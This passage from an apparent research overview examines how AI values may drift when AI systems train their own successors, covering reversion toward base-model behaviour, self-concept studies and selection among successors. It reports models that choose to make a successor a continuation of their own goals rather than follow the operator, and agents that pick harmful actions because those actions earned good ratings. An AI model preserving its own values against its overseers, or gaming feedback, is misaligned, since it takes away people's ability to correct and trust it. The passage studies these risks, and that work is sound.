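- Training can move between the two regions without passing through settings that perform badly.
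- Long training tends to end in the larger region, wherever it starts.

Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current systems, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was mostly benign even though it had no training to be harmless or honest. In a small test, they fine-tuned two models on general instructions that neither favoured nor opposed alignment. Llama-3-70B barely changed, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so.

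Another simulation followed 10,000 agents that drifted at different speeds. Whenever an agent became detectably misaligned, the simulation replaced it with an aligned one whose drift speed was drawn from the current population. Slow-drifting agents gradually became more common, and alignment fell only with the logarithm of time. A system that trains successors without checking for misalignment would lack this selection for slow drift.

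A reader of the post made a different objection, that damage to fine-tuning should by default return a model towards the behaviour of its base model. The reader expects this to produce some incoherent bad behaviour in current systems, but not misaligned goals. If s is a trait's level after fine-tuning and b is its level in the base model, a simple version of this idea is:

level after t rounds = b + (s − b)rᵗ

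Suppose the base model flags doubt in 30% of answers, fine-tuning raises this to 90%, and each later round of training preserves 80% of the remaining difference. After ten rounds the rate is 36%, so the model still flags doubt, but only slightly more often than the base model did. The same process can bring back a bad trait. If the base model flatters users in 50% of answers and fine-tuning reduces this to 10%, the rate rises back to 46% after ten rounds.

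Reversion would therefore erode whatever fine-tuning had added, including honesty training or a planted backdoor. It would leave good and bad traits from pretraining in place, and revive those that fine-tuning had suppressed. Earlier results partly fit this. De la Fuente and Conmy's aligned model and Glass and colleagues' edited models both moved back towards their earlier behaviour, but the earlier behaviour was that of an already fine-tuned model. Models may therefore revert to their state before the most recent and shallowest change, not to their pretrained state. In a long lineage, the state that models revert to could also change, especially if new models pretrain on text written by old ones.

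This premise is easier to test than the counting argument. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to raise a trait and another to lower it, then give both the same unrelated training. If traits revert, the two copies should converge on the original level, whereas if there is a general drift towards misalignment, both should move in the harmful direction.

### Would an AI system protect its own values?

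An AI system might deliberately choose its successor's values. Almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if later, more capable systems share it, so a goal-directed system has a reason to build successors that share its goals.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) gave models hypothetical control over a successor. In 96% of answers, the original models chose a successor that followed the human operator. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned copies on statements that described what the word "I" refers to but expressed no preferences or intentions. Copies that learned to identify with their model family, goal or preferences chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 43–48% of answers. The rate was 10–11% for copies that identified with their exact weights or running process, which a successor wouldn't share.

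In another scenario, models chose whether their successor would keep certain attributes of the current model, and none of the options was to follow the operator. Even the original models chose to keep their own preferences in 98% of answers. All the questions were multiple-choice, and no model actually trained a successor, so the study doesn't show what a model would do with real control.

One objection is that a system may not care whether its goals survive. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality, which concerns taking effective means to one's goals, doesn't require preserving those goals. A system that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue anything it still wants. Critics reply that a system which judges every option by its present goal would reject abandoning it. Both can be right, because the paper is about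 what rationality requires and the reply is about how one kind of system decides.

Many current agents may not consider how their work affects their successors' values. An agent asked to make code run faster, for example, will usually test and rewrite the code. It is unlikely to ask whether the code will help train a successor with different values.

A system that does care may be unable to preserve its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that aligning successors would be about as hard for AI systems as aligning AI is for people. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. It can train a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The first AI can't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal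 is spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret.

The AI may also fail to notice in time that its successor's goals have changed. In a shorter version of the argument, Salib adds that the altered successor would want to keep its new goals. To predict the change, the AI might first have to solve interpretability, the problem of reading a model's goals from its internal workings.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can align the result, so a rational system would wait before improving itself. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* leaves the order open, allowing that a system might want stable goals well before it can secure them, or might gain both the wish and the ability at about the same time.

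Stored copies of earlier models could help reveal when traits have changed. According to *AGI and lock in*, advanced AI would make it possible to preserve whole minds and consult them later about new situations. An AI system that trains its own successors could keep the first model and compare each successor's judgments with that model's. Current models can already be saved exactly, but a comparison finds only the differences that someone thinks to test for.

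Even if an AI system could preserve its traits in a successor, it would protect only the traits it values. An assistant that cares about honesty might make sure its successors say when they are unsure. If admitting uncertainty were only a habit of speech, the assistant would have no reason to check whether its successors did it. Researchers could test this by letting models prepare real training data for a successor and seeing which of their own traits the models protect without being asked.

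### Selection among successors

Suppose ninety-nine out of a hundred AI systems refuse to build a successor because they can't guarantee its values. The next generation then comes from the remaining one, which either doesn't care about its successor's values or wrongly thinks they are safe. Caution about successors could disappear this way even if most systems have it at first.

Selection also acts on traits that affect performance. If the models that score best get more computing power and train the next generation, each round favours the traits that helped them score well. Training is then effectively targeted at those traits, even if nobody chose them.

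*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that agents which keep learning after deployment can shift from the constraints of their original training to whatever their environment immediately rewards. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this without changing any weights. In 40 cases written for the test, they gave leading models records of past actions and the feedback on them. Several models, in more than 60% of cases, chose an action that had a good record but harmed the user or the business. In one example, a service agent offers unrequested refunds because refunds had earned good ratings.

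Unlike a preference for owls, some values give a model a motive to shape the training of its successors, and could spread as a result. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Alex Mallen's argument that values that favor seeking long-term influence are especially likely to be passed on for this reason.

The strength of this selection is uncertain. It needs variation between candidate successors and enough rounds to act on that variation. If a system learned to align its successors after a few rounds, there would be little variation left and few rounds in which selection could act. The evidence that models move towards useful values is also mixed. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different values and found that some values led to better scores than others. When agents could edit their values in every round, the gap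 between the best and worst scores shrank about threefold. The worst scores improved, as expected under selection for performance, but the best scores fell.

Traits that reduce performance, such as refusing tasks, asking permission or stopping to report a problem, are the most at risk of being lost, because selection would work against them in every round. The survival of traits with no effect on performance would depend on the processes discussed earlier, such as reversion, random change and the reuse of old outputs. Many safety traits are more vulnerable than a harmless quirk because safety often involves giving up some immediate success.

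The test used in training may or may not affect a model's habit of flagging doubt. If an automatic test checks only whether the code runs, a warning makes no difference to the score. If the test penalises long answers or counts a hedged answer as wrong, a warning lowers the score. The habit could even become useful if the next model relied on warnings to find mistakes. Researchers could start three lineages from the same model, each with a test that rewards, ignores or penalises expressions of doubt, and carry the weights forward within each lineage. Only the lineage whose test ignores doubt would show whether the habit persists by default.
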